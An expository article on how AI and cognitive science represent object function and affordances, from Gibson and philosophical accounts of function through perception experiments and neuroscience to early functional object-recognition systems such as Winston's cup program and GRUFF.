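# How Artificial Intelligence Represents the Function and Affordances of Objects, and Why the Problem Received Little Attention

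## What function and affordance mean

An object's function is what it is for. Its affordances are the actions it makes possible for a particular agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on and off since the 1970s on representing both in machines, because a robot needs more than an object's name to use it. The two ideas are easy to confuse, so suppose a garden contains a kitchen chair, a tree stump and a toddler's plastic stool. The chair's seat and the top of the stump are both 45 centimetres off the ground, and the stool is 20 centimetres high. An adult and a two-year-old both want to sit down.

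An object's *category* is what people call it, such as chair, stump or stool. Its *function* is what it is for. The chair and the stool are for sitting on, while the stump does not seem to be for anything, since it is only what the tree surgeon left behind. An object's *affordances* are what a given agent can do with it. The adult can easily sit on the chair or the stump, but can at best crouch on the stool. The child can sit on the stool, and will probably treat the stump as a table or as something to climb.

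An object's parts make its functions and affordances possible. The chair's legs carry the sitter's weight to the ground and stand far enough apart that the chair does not tip. The stump has no legs, but its roots hold it still. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (Ho, 2022) calls the way the parts do this *functioning* and uses a kettle to distinguish it from function. The kettle's function is to produce boiled water. Its functioning is the way electricity flows into the heating element, the element heats the water, and the arrangement of the parts gets as much of the heat as possible into the water.

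Category names convey much about what objects can be used for. Ho points out that someone who reports seeing a chair is usually telling the listener that there is somewhere to sit. But nobody can sit on a chair that is broken or occupied, and *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding*, a survey by Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali (2018), notes that object-recognition software still labels it "chair". Conversely, the stump is a decent seat, but people don't classify it as one.

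### What an object offers an agent

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun *affordance*. He used it in *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), in a passage on how perceivers learn about objects, and gave it a chapter, *The Theory of Affordances*, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). People usually cite the 1979 definition of affordances as what the environment offers the animal, what it "provides or furnishes, either for good or ill".

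Gibson wanted a word that would refer to both the animal and the environment. A surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high, where rigid means able to hold the particular animal's weight and knee-high means level with that animal's knee. A chair 45 centimetres high is about knee-high for an adult but about twice knee height for a child whose knee is 22 centimetres up. Grasping also depends on the animal's body. An object is graspable if two of its opposite surfaces are closer together than the span of the hand, so an adult can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

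The chair therefore affords sitting to the adult and hardly does to the child, although the chair is the same chair. It also affords the child a nasty fall, which is what "for good or ill" is there to cover. And none of this requires a name. A stone, in Gibson's example, can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, and a person who knows those uses can call the stone anything. (He also held that animals perceive affordances directly, a far more contested claim, and one that the definition does not need.)

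Psychologists have not settled what kind of thing an affordance is. Hassanin and colleagues review several proposals. Michael Turvey took an affordance to be a disposition of the environment that pairs with a disposition of the organism, as sugar's solubility pairs with water's ability to dissolve it. Thomas Stoffregen objected that Turvey had neglected the relationship between animal and environment. The roboticist Erol Şahin and colleagues added an observer to the agent and the environment, which allows for a robot that judges what a chair offers someone else. On Turvey's view, the stump affords sitting even when the garden is empty, just as sugar stays soluble in a dry cupboard. This is less obvious if the affordance belongs to stump and sitter together. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog commentary on the 1979 chapter, calls affordances "slightly weird"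 and describes the argument over them as ongoing. The dispute probably matters little to someone building a robot, since all of these views require facts about both the object and the agent.

Recent writing on AI tends to define affordances simply as "action possibilities". *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) uses that phrase and extends the idea over time. An animal chooses among the affordances around it by their predicted outcomes, and some of its actions create new affordances. For example, an adult might clear the flowerpots off the stump in order to sit on it.

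In *Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems*, Langley, Sridharan and Meadows (2018) treat an affordance as a three-way relation among a way of using an object, the object's structure and the agent's characteristics. A sledgehammer has the right shape for driving a spike, but it affords hammering only to someone strong enough to lift and swing it. They also argue that many affordances come in degrees. An adult can just about perch on a toddler's stool, but a system that answers only yes or no can't distinguish that from sitting comfortably on a stump.

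### Two accounts of what a thing is for

It is hard to say what makes it true that a chair is for sitting on, even though function seems a simpler idea than affordance. Philosophers have given two main answers, and they have considered organs such as hearts and kidneys as often as furniture.

Larry Wright's answer, in the 1973 article "Functions", is that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Chairs hold people up, and they also creak and collect coats, but only holding people up explains why anyone makes them. The stump has no function on this view, because its usefulness as a seat had no part in putting it there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the philosophical work of the following twenty years had in effect refined Wright's idea. Ruth Millikan's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its discussion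 of artefacts, emphasizes ancestry. People went on copying chairs because earlier chairs held sitters up, so a chair with a snapped leg is still supposed to do so. The main attraction of explaining function by origin is that a thing can fail at its purpose and still have it. A novel prototype that never works is harder to explain this way, because it has no ancestors and no successes, only an inventor who hoped it would work.

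*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that a part's function helps explain what a larger system can do, rather than why the part is there, as some philosophers had held. The heart's pumping explains how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. It does not explain why vertebrates have hearts, since an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. On this account, a part *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* can do ψ, when *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains *s*'s ability to do ψ partly by citing *x*'s ability to do φ. A worker's function on an assembly line is whatever that worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. A chair leg's function is to hold up the seat, relative to an account of how the chair supports a sitter. Critics reply that the definition is too broad.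 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a lump of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve, which would have a function under the definition. Cummins's answer was that which of the system's abilities matters depends on what the investigator wants to explain, and that an analysis is interesting only to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind. The dirt does badly by that standard, though the standard is rather vague.

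The stump fits neither account neatly. Nobody put it there as a seat, but if the family sits on it every evening for ten years, it seems natural to call it the garden seat. Cummins allows this in a footnote, where he says that a stone someone standardly uses to sharpen knives has that function. Beth Preston, another philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, keeps both kinds of function. A plate has the proper function of holding food because of its history, and it can also function as a saucer under a potted plant because of its role in that arrangement. It is harder to say how much use it takes to establish a function. On Karen Neander's view, a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. That seems too permissive, because it would turn every improvisation into a function and leave no way to distinguish using a thing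 for its purpose from making do with it.

### How AI researchers use the words

In their survey, Hassanin and colleagues say that affordances depend directly on the actor, whereas function is a permanent property of the object, whoever uses it. The distinction is useful, and it gives the right result for the chair, which is for sitting on even when only a two-year-old is around. "Permanent" is too strong, though, if a stump can become a seat because someone sits on it every evening for ten years. The survey is also not quite consistent, because it says a broken chair that can no longer be sat on has changed in the functions it offers.

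Ho uses "function" and "affordance" almost interchangeably. One can say that the function of a jet engine is to provide thrust that moves an aeroplane, or that the engine affords the aeroplane's movement, and Ho thinks the difference is largely grammatical, with "afford" being a handier verb. The substitution works in most of the cases Ho tries, but it fails for Gibson's example of a cliff edge, which affords injury. Ho attributes this to a quirk of language but grants that there may be good reasons for a finer distinction. The cliff seems to be one of them, because a robot ought to know both that a cliff can injure a walker and that this is not its function.

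Even people who build systems to predict affordances often come close to treating them as function. Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) observe in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* that such systems commonly learn from human annotators' labels on objects and treat the result as a property of the object. The annotator marks where a human hand could take hold, but a robot's two-fingered gripper may be unable to reach that spot or close around it.

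From here on, *function* means what an object is for, as determined by its design, its accepted use or its role in a larger system. This definition covers Wright's chairs and Cummins's parts, as well as the stump that becomes a seat by custom. *Affordance* means an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent with a particular body. The shoe heel that drives one nail affords hammering, but hammering is not its function. Using it this way is *tool substitution*, which means using an object for a job it was not made for because its properties suit the job. These definitions apply even where an author under discussion uses the words differently.

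### How a machine can hold this knowledge

An affordance exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, so Langley and colleagues distinguish affordances in the environment from an agent's internal representation of them. Only the representation can be wrong.

AI systems represent function and affordances in two broad ways. An *explicit representation* is a fact written in a form that people or programs can read, check and reason with, such as a rule that an agent can use a hammer only if the hammer weighs less than the agent can lift. An *implicit representation* is knowledge that shows in a system's behaviour or internal activity but is not written out anywhere in the system, much as most cyclists can balance but few could write down how. Hand-written programs can have implicit representations, as learned ones can. Ho's 1987 program, which Ho describes as implicit, identified chairs by a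 functional definition but kept its knowledge of function in its procedures, where nothing else could reason with it.

Most implicit representation today is in neural networks. A *neural network* is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units determine its output. Training adjusts those strengths a little at a time until the outputs match a large set of examples, called the *training data*.

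Yaseen and colleagues built a network that takes in an object's shape, as a cloud of points in space, and 21 numbers that describe how far a robot's arm reaches, how wide its gripper opens and how far each joint turns. The network gives each point on the object one of three labels: the robot can grasp the object there, it can wrap its gripper around the object there, or neither. The training data began as human labels on tools and household objects. A simulated robot arm then tried each labelled point from five directions, with each object in 200 different positions on a table. A point kept its human label only if at least one of the five attempts lifted the object safely.

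The trained network did better than a version without the 21 numbers. The experiment illustrates Gibson's point about bodies, although the evidence comes from simulation and from two grippers on the same arm. The network's knowledge that a narrow gripper can't grasp a wide handle shows only in the labels, not in any explicit rule.

A *policy* is the rule, now usually learned, by which an agent picks its next action from what it currently observes. A policy for sitting down would take in the view of the chair and output movements of the legs and hips. A network that only labels points on an object is not a policy, because it doesn't choose actions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so that researchers can compare systems. The 3D AffordanceNet benchmark tests how well a system can mark the regions of a three-dimensional shape that support a given action.

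### Four tests

How could one tell whether a system represents function at all? Ho proposes four abilities to look for.

- **Recognising.** The system can tell that an object would serve a given function. In the garden, it counts the stump as a possible seat. Ho's own hard case is the Balans chair, a kneeling chair that looks almost nothing like an ordinary one, so that a system which knows chairs only by their looks would be likely to miss it.
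- **Explaining.** The system can give the object's purpose and the way its parts achieve it, for instance that the chair topples without a front leg because the sitter's weight then falls outside the remaining three.
- **Using.** The system can put the object to work, including in situations it has not met before. Someone who recognises a Balans chair as a chair may still have to work out where the knees go.
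- **Inventing.** The system can design something new that serves the function, without a blind search through every possible arrangement of parts. If the child had no stool, it might propose sawing a length of the trunk to 20 centimetres and fixing a back to it.

Ho's own framework is a language for writing out functions as chains of causes. Ho designed it for recognition, explanation and use, and left invention for later work.

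People often have some of these abilities without the others. Nearly everyone can use a kettle, fewer can explain how it switches itself off, and very few could design one. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a person or a machine would pass the rest. Ho goes further and concludes from the list that a system can meet it properly only if its representations are explicit and causal and its symbols connect to real things. The tests alone do not establish this, because they concern what a system can do, and a network with no readable rule about seats might still recognise the stump and steer a robot onto it. An explicit representation has the clearest advantage in explanation, because the causal steps are already written down.

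## How people and animals perceive what objects offer

People can usually tell whether they could climb, grip or sit on an object before touching it. This ability is the obvious standard for judging machines, so it helps to know how accurate people are and where they make mistakes.

### Stairs

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the American psychologist William Warren published the first experiments specifically on affordances in 1984. He wanted to know whether people can tell by looking which stairs they can climb, and began by working out which stairs they actually could.

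Picture someone stepping up without using hands or knees. The back leg stands straight on the lower step, so the hip is one leg length, *L*, above that step. The front foot goes on the next step and the front knee folds. If it folds completely, the thigh lies back down along the shin, and the hip sits above the front foot by only the length of the lower leg minus the length of the thigh. The hip has to be at both heights at once. So the tallest climbable riser (the vertical face of a step) is

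*R* = *L* + *L*₁ − *L*₂

where *L*₁ is the thigh and *L*₂ the lower leg including the foot. Since a whole leg is thigh plus lower leg, this comes to twice the thigh. With ordinary adult proportions, in which the thigh makes up about 44 per cent of the leg, it is 0.88 *L*.

A person can climb a step as a stair if its height is at most 0.88 times their leg length. The limit is therefore 66 centimetres for a climber with 75-centimetre legs and about 84 centimetres for one with 95-centimetre legs, so only the taller person can climb a 75-centimetre step this way.

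Warren showed pictures of stairs with risers of different heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people and asked which ones they could climb. The tall group accepted higher risers, but the difference nearly disappeared when Warren divided each group's limit by its leg length. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) gives this ratio as 0.88. Warren derived it from the geometry of legs, without fitting it to people's judgements. Warren also measured how much energy people used on stairs of different heights. The riser that took the least energy was about a quarter of leg length (roughly 19 centimetres for the short climber and 24 for the tall one), and people preferred the look of stairs close to that height.

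Researchers who studied older adults had to add leg strength and flexibility to the leg-length model. Still, the leg-length study sets a fairly demanding standard. A system that has learned "steps over 70 centimetres are unclimbable" would be wrong about both climbers. To be right about both, it would need some information about the body, such as the 21 numbers that the robot network of Yaseen and colleagues takes as input.

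### Handles

Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis tested whether people register an object's affordances without being asked about them. In their 1998 experiment, people saw pictures of household objects with handles and pressed a key with the left or right hand to say whether each object was upright or upside down. The handle's direction was irrelevant to the answer, but people responded faster when it pointed toward the side of the hand they were using. In a follow-up, participants answered with two fingers of the same hand and the advantage disappeared, which suggested that seeing the handle had prepared a particular hand to grasp it.

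That reading has been hard to defend. *Does a look of fear prompt to act?* describes the rival explanation, that a handle draws attention to one side of the screen simply because it sticks out, and people are generally quicker to press a key on the side they are attending to. On this account, an arrow-shaped smudge should produce the same effect as a teapot.

The two explanations make different predictions, but repeated tests have not settled which is right. Ambrosecchia, Marino and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial stimulus-response compatibility and affordance effects*, had people practise pressing the key on the opposite side from a stimulus and then do a handle task. If one mechanism produced both effects, the practice should have carried over in the same way, and they concluded that the mechanisms differ. On the other side, Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021) list earlier experiments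 in which the handle effect vanished or reversed, including one in which 54 people judged the colour of beer mugs and teapots. Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, ran a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the data come in. Their 68 participants judged whether objects were upright and, in separate blocks, whether they were red or green. Handles made no significant difference once the design controlled for left-right matching.

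It would therefore be rash to rely on the claim that seeing a mug automatically prepares the hand to grasp it. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with function. According to *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use*, Tucker and Ellis's interpretation was originally vague on this point, and the later work concluded that the effect fits an object's graspable structure much better than its use. A person could respond the same way to a handle on a machine whose purpose they had never learned.

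### Candles, boxes and design

Knowing what an object is for can also make it harder to see other uses for it. The German psychologist Karl Duncker gave people small candles, tacks, matches and little cardboard boxes and asked them to fix the candles to a door. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. All seven participants who received the boxes empty solved the problem, but only three of the seven who received them filled with candles, tacks and matches did. These groups were very small, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with nearly sixty people and found a similar gap, with 86 per cent solving it when the boxes were empty and 41 per cent when they were full.

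Duncker called this *functional fixedness*. When a box is holding tacks, it looks like a container, and people have trouble seeing it as a shelf. They know that cardboard can support a candle, but they don't think of this because the box is already being used for something else.

Young children seem to escape functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing a new use for an object when its usual use is in mind. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter (2000) told five-, six- and seven-year-olds about a puppet that wanted a toy from a high shelf, and gave them a box and some building blocks, too few to reach the toy. The solution was to turn the box over and build on top of it. When the box was first shown with things inside, the six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of building on it than when it was empty, as adults would. The five-year-olds were not slowed, and they solved the problem faster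 than the seven-year-olds.

German and Defeyter explain the difference between younger and older children by how they understand function, rather than by how much they know about boxes. They think a five-year-old regards an object's function as whatever somebody wants to do with it, so one goal is as good as another. By about seven, children put the purpose the object was made for ahead of other uses. Growing up among shops may not explain the change, since German and Clark Barrett later found functional fixedness among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who live with far fewer manufactured objects.

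Other experiments have directly tested how people understand an object's purpose. Adi Matan and Susan Carey (2001) described objects that one person made for one use and another person used differently, such as something made for brewing tea but used for watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds tended to call it a teapot, but four-year-olds did not reliably do so. Deborah Kelemen has reported that children may favour the maker's intention a little earlier, at four or five, when asked what an object is *for* instead of what it is called. Kelemen also found that children of that age assign purposes far too readily, saying for example that clouds are for raining and lions are for going in the zoo.

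In 1996, Paul Bloom explained the adult pattern by proposing that people count something as a chair if they think someone intended to make a chair and succeeded. This accounts for broken chairs and peculiar modern ones, which rules based on shape or present usefulness do not. Susan Gelman and Bloom tested the idea by telling participants how an object had come about. Even three-year-olds tended to call a newspaper a hat when told that someone had deliberately folded it into that shape, but they were more likely to call it newspaper when the shape was accidental.

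This is a problem for any system that learns function from pictures, because a hat made on purpose looks the same as one made by accident. A robot may not need to know how a hat was made, since both would keep the rain off about equally poorly.

### Picked up or worked out?

Warren's climbers knew, in some sense, when a riser was less than 0.88 of their leg length, without calculating it. Gibson proposed an explanation that he himself called radical: the light reaching the eye may already contain the information about what surfaces afford, so that perceiving a surface and perceiving its affordances are one act. Mace summarized the position as the view that perception is direct, with no images, memories or stored frameworks in between. Rodney Brooks later defended a similar view for robots, arguing that they could do without explicit models of the world.

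Most textbooks start from the opposite premise, that perception requires inference. The eye receives a flat image, and a small chair nearby, a large chair far away, and countless other scenes can all produce the same one. Mathematicians call the problem of recovering the scene *ill-posed* because the image alone does not determine the answer. On this view, the perceiver must add knowledge from elsewhere, such as how big chairs tend to be, and infer the most likely scene.

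Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, objects that if an animal needs knowledge of the world in order to see, it is unclear how the animal or its ancestors ever got that knowledge by looking. Warren instead proposes searching for some complex pattern in the stimulation that, in the conditions where the animal lives, reliably occurs with the property that matters to the animal.

Doorways give the cleanest example. Suppose that a person with an eye height *E* stands on level ground and looks at a gap of width *G*. The foot of the gap lies at an angle γ below the horizon, and the gap spans an angle α from side to side. The distance to the gap is *E*/tan γ, and its width is twice that distance times tan(α/2). Divide by *E* and the distance drops out:

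*G*/*E* = 2 tan(α/2) / tan γ

Every term on the right side of the equation is an angle at the eye. If a person's eyes are 160 centimetres up and a gap 80 centimetres wide is four metres away, tan γ is 0.4 and tan(α/2) is 0.1. The ratio of gap width to eye height is therefore 0.5, and it stays the same as the person walks closer. Shoulder width is a fairly constant fraction of eye height, about 0.28 for someone with 45-centimetre shoulders, so this gap is about 1.8 shoulder-widths wide. In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang found that both broad and slight people start to turn their shoulders when a gap is narrower than about 1.3 shoulder-widths. They also raised the floor near the gap without telling the viewers, which lowered the viewers' effective eye height, and the viewers judged narrower gaps to be passable. This should happen if people use the ratio, and it is hard to explain if they are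 recalling how wide doorways usually are.

Some of the best cases come from other animals. The elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, produces a weak electric field around itself and senses how objects distort it. A nearby object casts an electrical "shadow" on the fish's skin. The shadow's size and strength depend on the object's distance, size and material, so working out distance from the shadow looks like another ill-posed problem. Gerhard von der Emde's group found that the steepness of the shadow's edge divided by the shadow's peak strength depends on distance and hardly at all on size or material. Fish trained to swim to the nearer of two objects behaved as though they used this ratio. Metal spheres are the one exception. A sphere at 3 centimetres gives the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish misjudge the sphere's distance by that amount.

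The sphere result supports Gibson's view because it shows the fish relying on a particular pattern, but it also shows that this reliance can lead to errors. A fish that could remember bumping into metal spheres might correct for them, but this one rarely needs to because rivers contain very few.

In 1981, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a serious attack on direct perception. They accepted that light carries a lot of information, but objected that Gibson had put no limit on what counts as "picked up". If an animal can pick up any property it manages to perceive, then "picked up" is just another word for "perceived". If pickup is limited, say to properties linked by law to some pattern in the light, then the theory leaves out much of what people notice about objects. Gibson had claimed that a postbox affords posting letters to someone in a community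 with a postal system, but no law of optics links red paint to the collection of mail. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that a lost sailor may look straight at the Pole Star and remain lost, because the star helps only if the sailor sees it *as* the Pole Star, and that takes knowledge.

A Gibsonian can reply that people learn to notice things. On Warren's account, the regularities that make a pattern informative, such as gravity holding objects to the ground, are facts about the animal's environment, and the animal need not mentally represent them. This reply seems good for doorways but less convincing for postboxes, where the regularity is a social arrangement that a visitor from elsewhere would not learn by looking at the box.

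The evidence seems to divide between affordance and function. Whether a step is climbable or a gap passable depends on how surfaces fit a body, and people can judge this remarkably well from the right ratio. What an object is for depends on its makers and users. German and Defeyter's children all saw the same box, but whether it was hard to see as a step depended on their age, and so on something they brought with them. A supporter of direct perception could argue that the older children had merely learned to attend to different features, and no experiment here rules that out, but "learned to attend" then means much the same as "remembered".

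### In the brain

Neuroscientists have found a roughly similar division in the visual system. Visual signals leave the back of the brain along two main routes. The *dorsal stream* runs up towards the parietal lobe and helps guide movement, while the *ventral stream* runs down into the temporal lobe and supports recognition.

The best-known evidence that grasping an object and knowing what it is for are partly separate abilities comes from D.F., a patient whom Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the ventral stream. D.F. could not say which way a slot was tilted, or turn a card to match it, but could post the card through the slot almost normally. When given everyday tools, D.F. reached out with a well-shaped grip but often took hold of the wrong part for using them.

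According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, the dorsal stream specifies several possible actions at once, while the ventral stream and the frontal lobes supply the information for choosing among them. The dorsal stream also seems to contain partly separate circuits for different kinds of action, such as reaching, climbing and feeding. On this view, a monkey in front of a fruit would partly prepare both to reach and to climb before choosing between them. This account is a theoretical synthesis, and the actual division is certainly less clean because the two streams exchange signals throughout.

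Other studies look for affordances in the pattern of activity across a brain region, using *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers record the pattern that each stimulus evokes and calculate how much the patterns differ for every pair of stimuli. They then compare these differences with another set, such as how differently people rate the same stimuli. If the two sets agree, stimuli that people rate as similar tend to evoke similar patterns in the region.

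Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026), in *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, studied the entorhinal cortex, an area deep in the temporal lobe that helps animals keep track of where they are. They used numbers as places and additions or subtractions as actions. Participants learned by trial and error that from one number they could go up by 1 or 2, from another down by 1 or 2, and from others up or down by 2, in a pattern that repeated every five numbers. They got 88.8 per cent right on numbers they had never seen. Fifty-seven of them then looked at the numbers one at a time in a brain scanner. In the right entorhinal cortex, numbers that allowed the same moves evoked more similar patterns of activity, even after accounting for how far apart the numbers were in the network of moves. People's eyes also drifted further right for numbers that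 allowed only additions than for numbers that allowed only subtractions, and those whose eyes drifted more did better at the task.

The finding is suggestive, but the statistical support is modest (p = 0.019 on a one-sided test), and there was no effect in the left entorhinal cortex. More importantly, Eperon and colleagues say that they use "affordance" to mean the set of operations available from a state, with no bodily movement required. Their finding is relevant to how brains store which moves are possible, in chess for instance, but has little bearing on how people see that a stump will hold them.

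The most direct comparison of people, brains and machines concerns ways of getting about. Clemens Bartnik and Iris Groen at the University of Amsterdam collected 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes with no prominent people or objects, and 152 people labelled them online. The labels covered which of six actions each scene allowed, among them walking, swimming and climbing, and also its objects, its materials, its overall properties and the type of scene. About 22 people judged each picture on each question. As Bartnik and Groen (2023) reported in *Humans and CNNs see differently*, the tables for objects, materials and the like agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.61, while the table for actions agreed with them only at 0.3. Knowing what is in a scene and what it is made of leaves out much of what people think they could do there. (The ratings are averages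 over the people who judged each picture, so the study doesn't test whether a short and a tall person see different scenes, as Warren's did.)

The researchers used 90 of the photographs in the scanner. Participants saw each picture 18 times over three tasks: naming possible actions, naming objects, and an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. In the first 12 people, the three regions of visual cortex that respond most to scenes matched the action table better than any of the others. After the group had scanned 20 people, the conference abstract *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024) reported a stronger match when participants were judging actions or objects than during the unrelated task. But the journal article, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), concludes that the representation does not depend on the task. The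 change matters because only a representation that appears regardless of the task fits the idea that people see affordances without trying, and the revision makes that conclusion look less certain. Scalp electrode recordings suggest that affordance information appears within 200 milliseconds.

Bartnik and colleagues then made the same kind of table from the internal activity of neural networks. Networks trained to name scenes or objects matched people's judgements of objects considerably better than their judgements of actions. This contradicts Bonner and Epstein's *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (2018), which found that a network trained only to classify scenes predicted activity very well in the occipital place area, one of the same three regions. But Bonner and Epstein studied only where in the immediate surroundings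 a person could and could not walk. That depends largely on open floor and obstacles, and a network might well learn it while learning to tell kitchens from corridors. Training to classify scenes may not be enough for a network to distinguish water a person could swim in from a slope a person could climb.

The match with people improved when the Amsterdam group trained networks directly on the action labels or used language descriptions of the actions, but no model they tested fully captured human judgements. In an earlier preprint of the work, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, the best match came from combining a network's visual features with a language model's representations. According to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), GPT-4 also fell short of people. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is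 a poor guide to current models. The result for the scene-naming networks will probably stay relevant longer, because it concerns what a network learns about actions when it is trained only to name scenes.

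## Recognising objects by functional definitions

Long before anyone could train a neural network on photographs, some AI researchers tried to recognise objects by their function. They wrote down what a kind of object has to do for its user, turned that into tests of shape, and ran the tests on new objects. A chair was anything that passed the tests for holding up a sitter. A program could therefore recognise a chair of an unfamiliar design, which is hard for a program that compares objects with stored models of particular chairs.

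Work on functional reasoning in AI goes back at least to 1971, when Peter Freeman and Allen Newell published a model of how designers reason about function. Ho credits them with recognising that early how important the subject is to the field. In their model, each component provides some functions and needs others. A knife blade, for example, provides cutting but needs something to hold it by, which a handle provides. Designing means matching the functions provided to those needed until every need is met. Because the model doesn't represent shape, a program using it couldn't look at a handle and discover that it is for holding, so somebody has to state this.

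Linking function to shape was the harder problem. At MIT, Patrick Winston had written a program that learned what an arch is from drawings of block structures, including "near misses" that were almost arches. *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures* (Freiling, 1973) proposed that the program's descriptions also cover what the objects do.

A functional definition is difficult to write even for a chair. Bicici and St. Amant (2003), in *Reasoning About the Functionality of Tools and Physical Artifacts*, point out that "something that you can sit on" also describes the floor, food and other people. A definition that requires a seat between a back and a set of legs excludes overturned pails and conveniently shaped rocks. Researchers wanted a definition that includes the pail but excludes the floor.

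### Winston's cup

In *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, Winston, Binford and colleagues (1982) started from function because "It is too hard to tell vision systems what things look like." They thought it easier to tell a system what things are for and let it learn their physical descriptions. Their work became a conference paper in 1983, and machine-learning researchers took up its main example, a cup.

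A person first tells the program that a cup is stable, liftable and an open vessel. A camera can't measure these properties directly, so the program uses precedents to connect them to physical ones. Precedents are descriptions of familiar objects that explain why the objects have these properties. A brick is stable because its bottom is flat, a suitcase is liftable because it is light and has a handle, and a bowl is an open vessel because it has a hollow that points upwards.

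The person then describes a particular object in English. Bicici and St. Amant explain that a second program, ACRONYM, turns this description into a model built from generalised cylinders, which are solids formed by moving a cross-section along an axis. The model also needs facts that vision could not supply, such as weight. The cup program then tries to show that the object meets each functional requirement. If it succeeds, it stores the relevant physical features as an if-then rule, which it can use to recognise similar cups without reasoning about their function again.

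Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) restated the example as a handful of logical rules:

- An object is a cup if it is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- It is liftable if it is light and has a handle.
- It is stable if it has a flat bottom.
- It is an open vessel if it has a concavity that points upwards.

The program's one training example is a light object that has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity, and belongs to Edgar. The proof that it is a cup uses all of these facts except the owner, so the program learns that any object with the other features is a cup. One example is enough because the functional definition determines which features matter. Without it, the program would have to see other people's cups to learn that the owner is irrelevant.

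The learned rule follows logically from what the program already had, so it is mainly a convenience that lets the program look for features instead of constructing a proof. The rule also has the same gaps as the definitions. The program rejects a paper cup because it has no handle and the rules as written include no other way of lifting things, but it accepts a small saucepan as a cup.

Jonathan Connell and Michael Brady applied similar ideas to hand tools in 1987, working from two-dimensional shapes. Bicici and St. Amant report that their program learned to represent a hammer as having a graspable portion and a striking surface, each defined geometrically. A graspable portion was straight and elongated, with sides that curved only slightly. If there was no hammer, the program could match the description to another tool and propose hitting with that, an example of tool substitution. The descriptions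 were long, with even simple shapes typically needing between 50 and 300 assertions and a tack hammer needing 51.

### How GRUFF classifies a shape

Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, at the University of South Florida, developed the idea furthest with a system called GRUFF, for "Generic Representation Using Form and Function". They described it as the first implemented system to recognise three-dimensional objects from a purely functional definition (Stark and Bowyer, 1991). The popular method at the time was to store an exact geometric model of every object to be recognised, so the database grew with each new object.

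GRUFF takes in the kind of shape that design software produces, described as a list of flat faces and the coordinates of their corners. The shape has real dimensions, so it can be too big or too small. It has no labels and may be lying on its side. The program first lists everything that might serve as a working part, including single surfaces, groups of surfaces that act together (such as the slats of a chair back) and solid chunks of the object.

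It then applies five kinds of test.

- **Dimensions.** Is the surface the right width and depth, and could it be at the right height?
- **Relative orientation.** Is the angle between two surfaces within the allowed range? A seat should be roughly parallel to the ground and an upright back roughly at right angles to the seat.
- **Proximity.** Is one part in the right place relative to another? A back has to be close to the seat, above it and roughly centred on it.
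- **Clearance.** Is there room for the user? A seat needs space above it for the torso and in front of it for the legs.
- **Stability.** Will the object stay up with somebody on it?

The stability test involves some simple physics. The program finds the points where the object touches the ground and draws the smallest convex outline around them. There must be at least three points that are not in a line. The object stands on its own if a vertical line down from its centre of mass lands inside the outline. Stark and Bowyer then add weight at various points on the seat, which shifts the centre of mass. If the chair has mass *m* and is centred at **c**, and a sitter of mass *M* presses down at **s**, the combined centre is

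(*m***c** + *M***s**) / (*m* + *M*)

When a 70-kilogram person sits on a 5-kilogram chair, their combined centre of mass is fourteen-fifteenths of the way from the chair's centre of mass to the person's. A light chair can therefore be stable when empty but tip over when someone sits near the edge. The calculation assumes that the chair has the same density throughout.

The definition of a chair is a tree with four main branches: conventional chair, Balans (kneeling) chair, lounge chair and highchair. A conventional chair needs a sittable surface and stable support. One with a back is a straight-back chair, and a straight-back chair with arms is an armchair. Each requirement has minimum, maximum and average values, which Stark and Bowyer took from published ergonomic research.

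Stark and Bowyer trace an armchair through the program. Three of its surfaces are the right size for sitting on: the seat, the back and the underside of the seat. For each one, the program works out how to turn the chair to make that surface level. The back fails the height test because nothing would hold it at the height of a seat. The underside passes that test but fails the stability test because the chair won't stand steadily upside down, which leaves only the seat. The program then finds a surface that can serve as a back and a pair of level surfaces at the sides that can serve as arms, so it labels the parts and classifies the object as an armchair.

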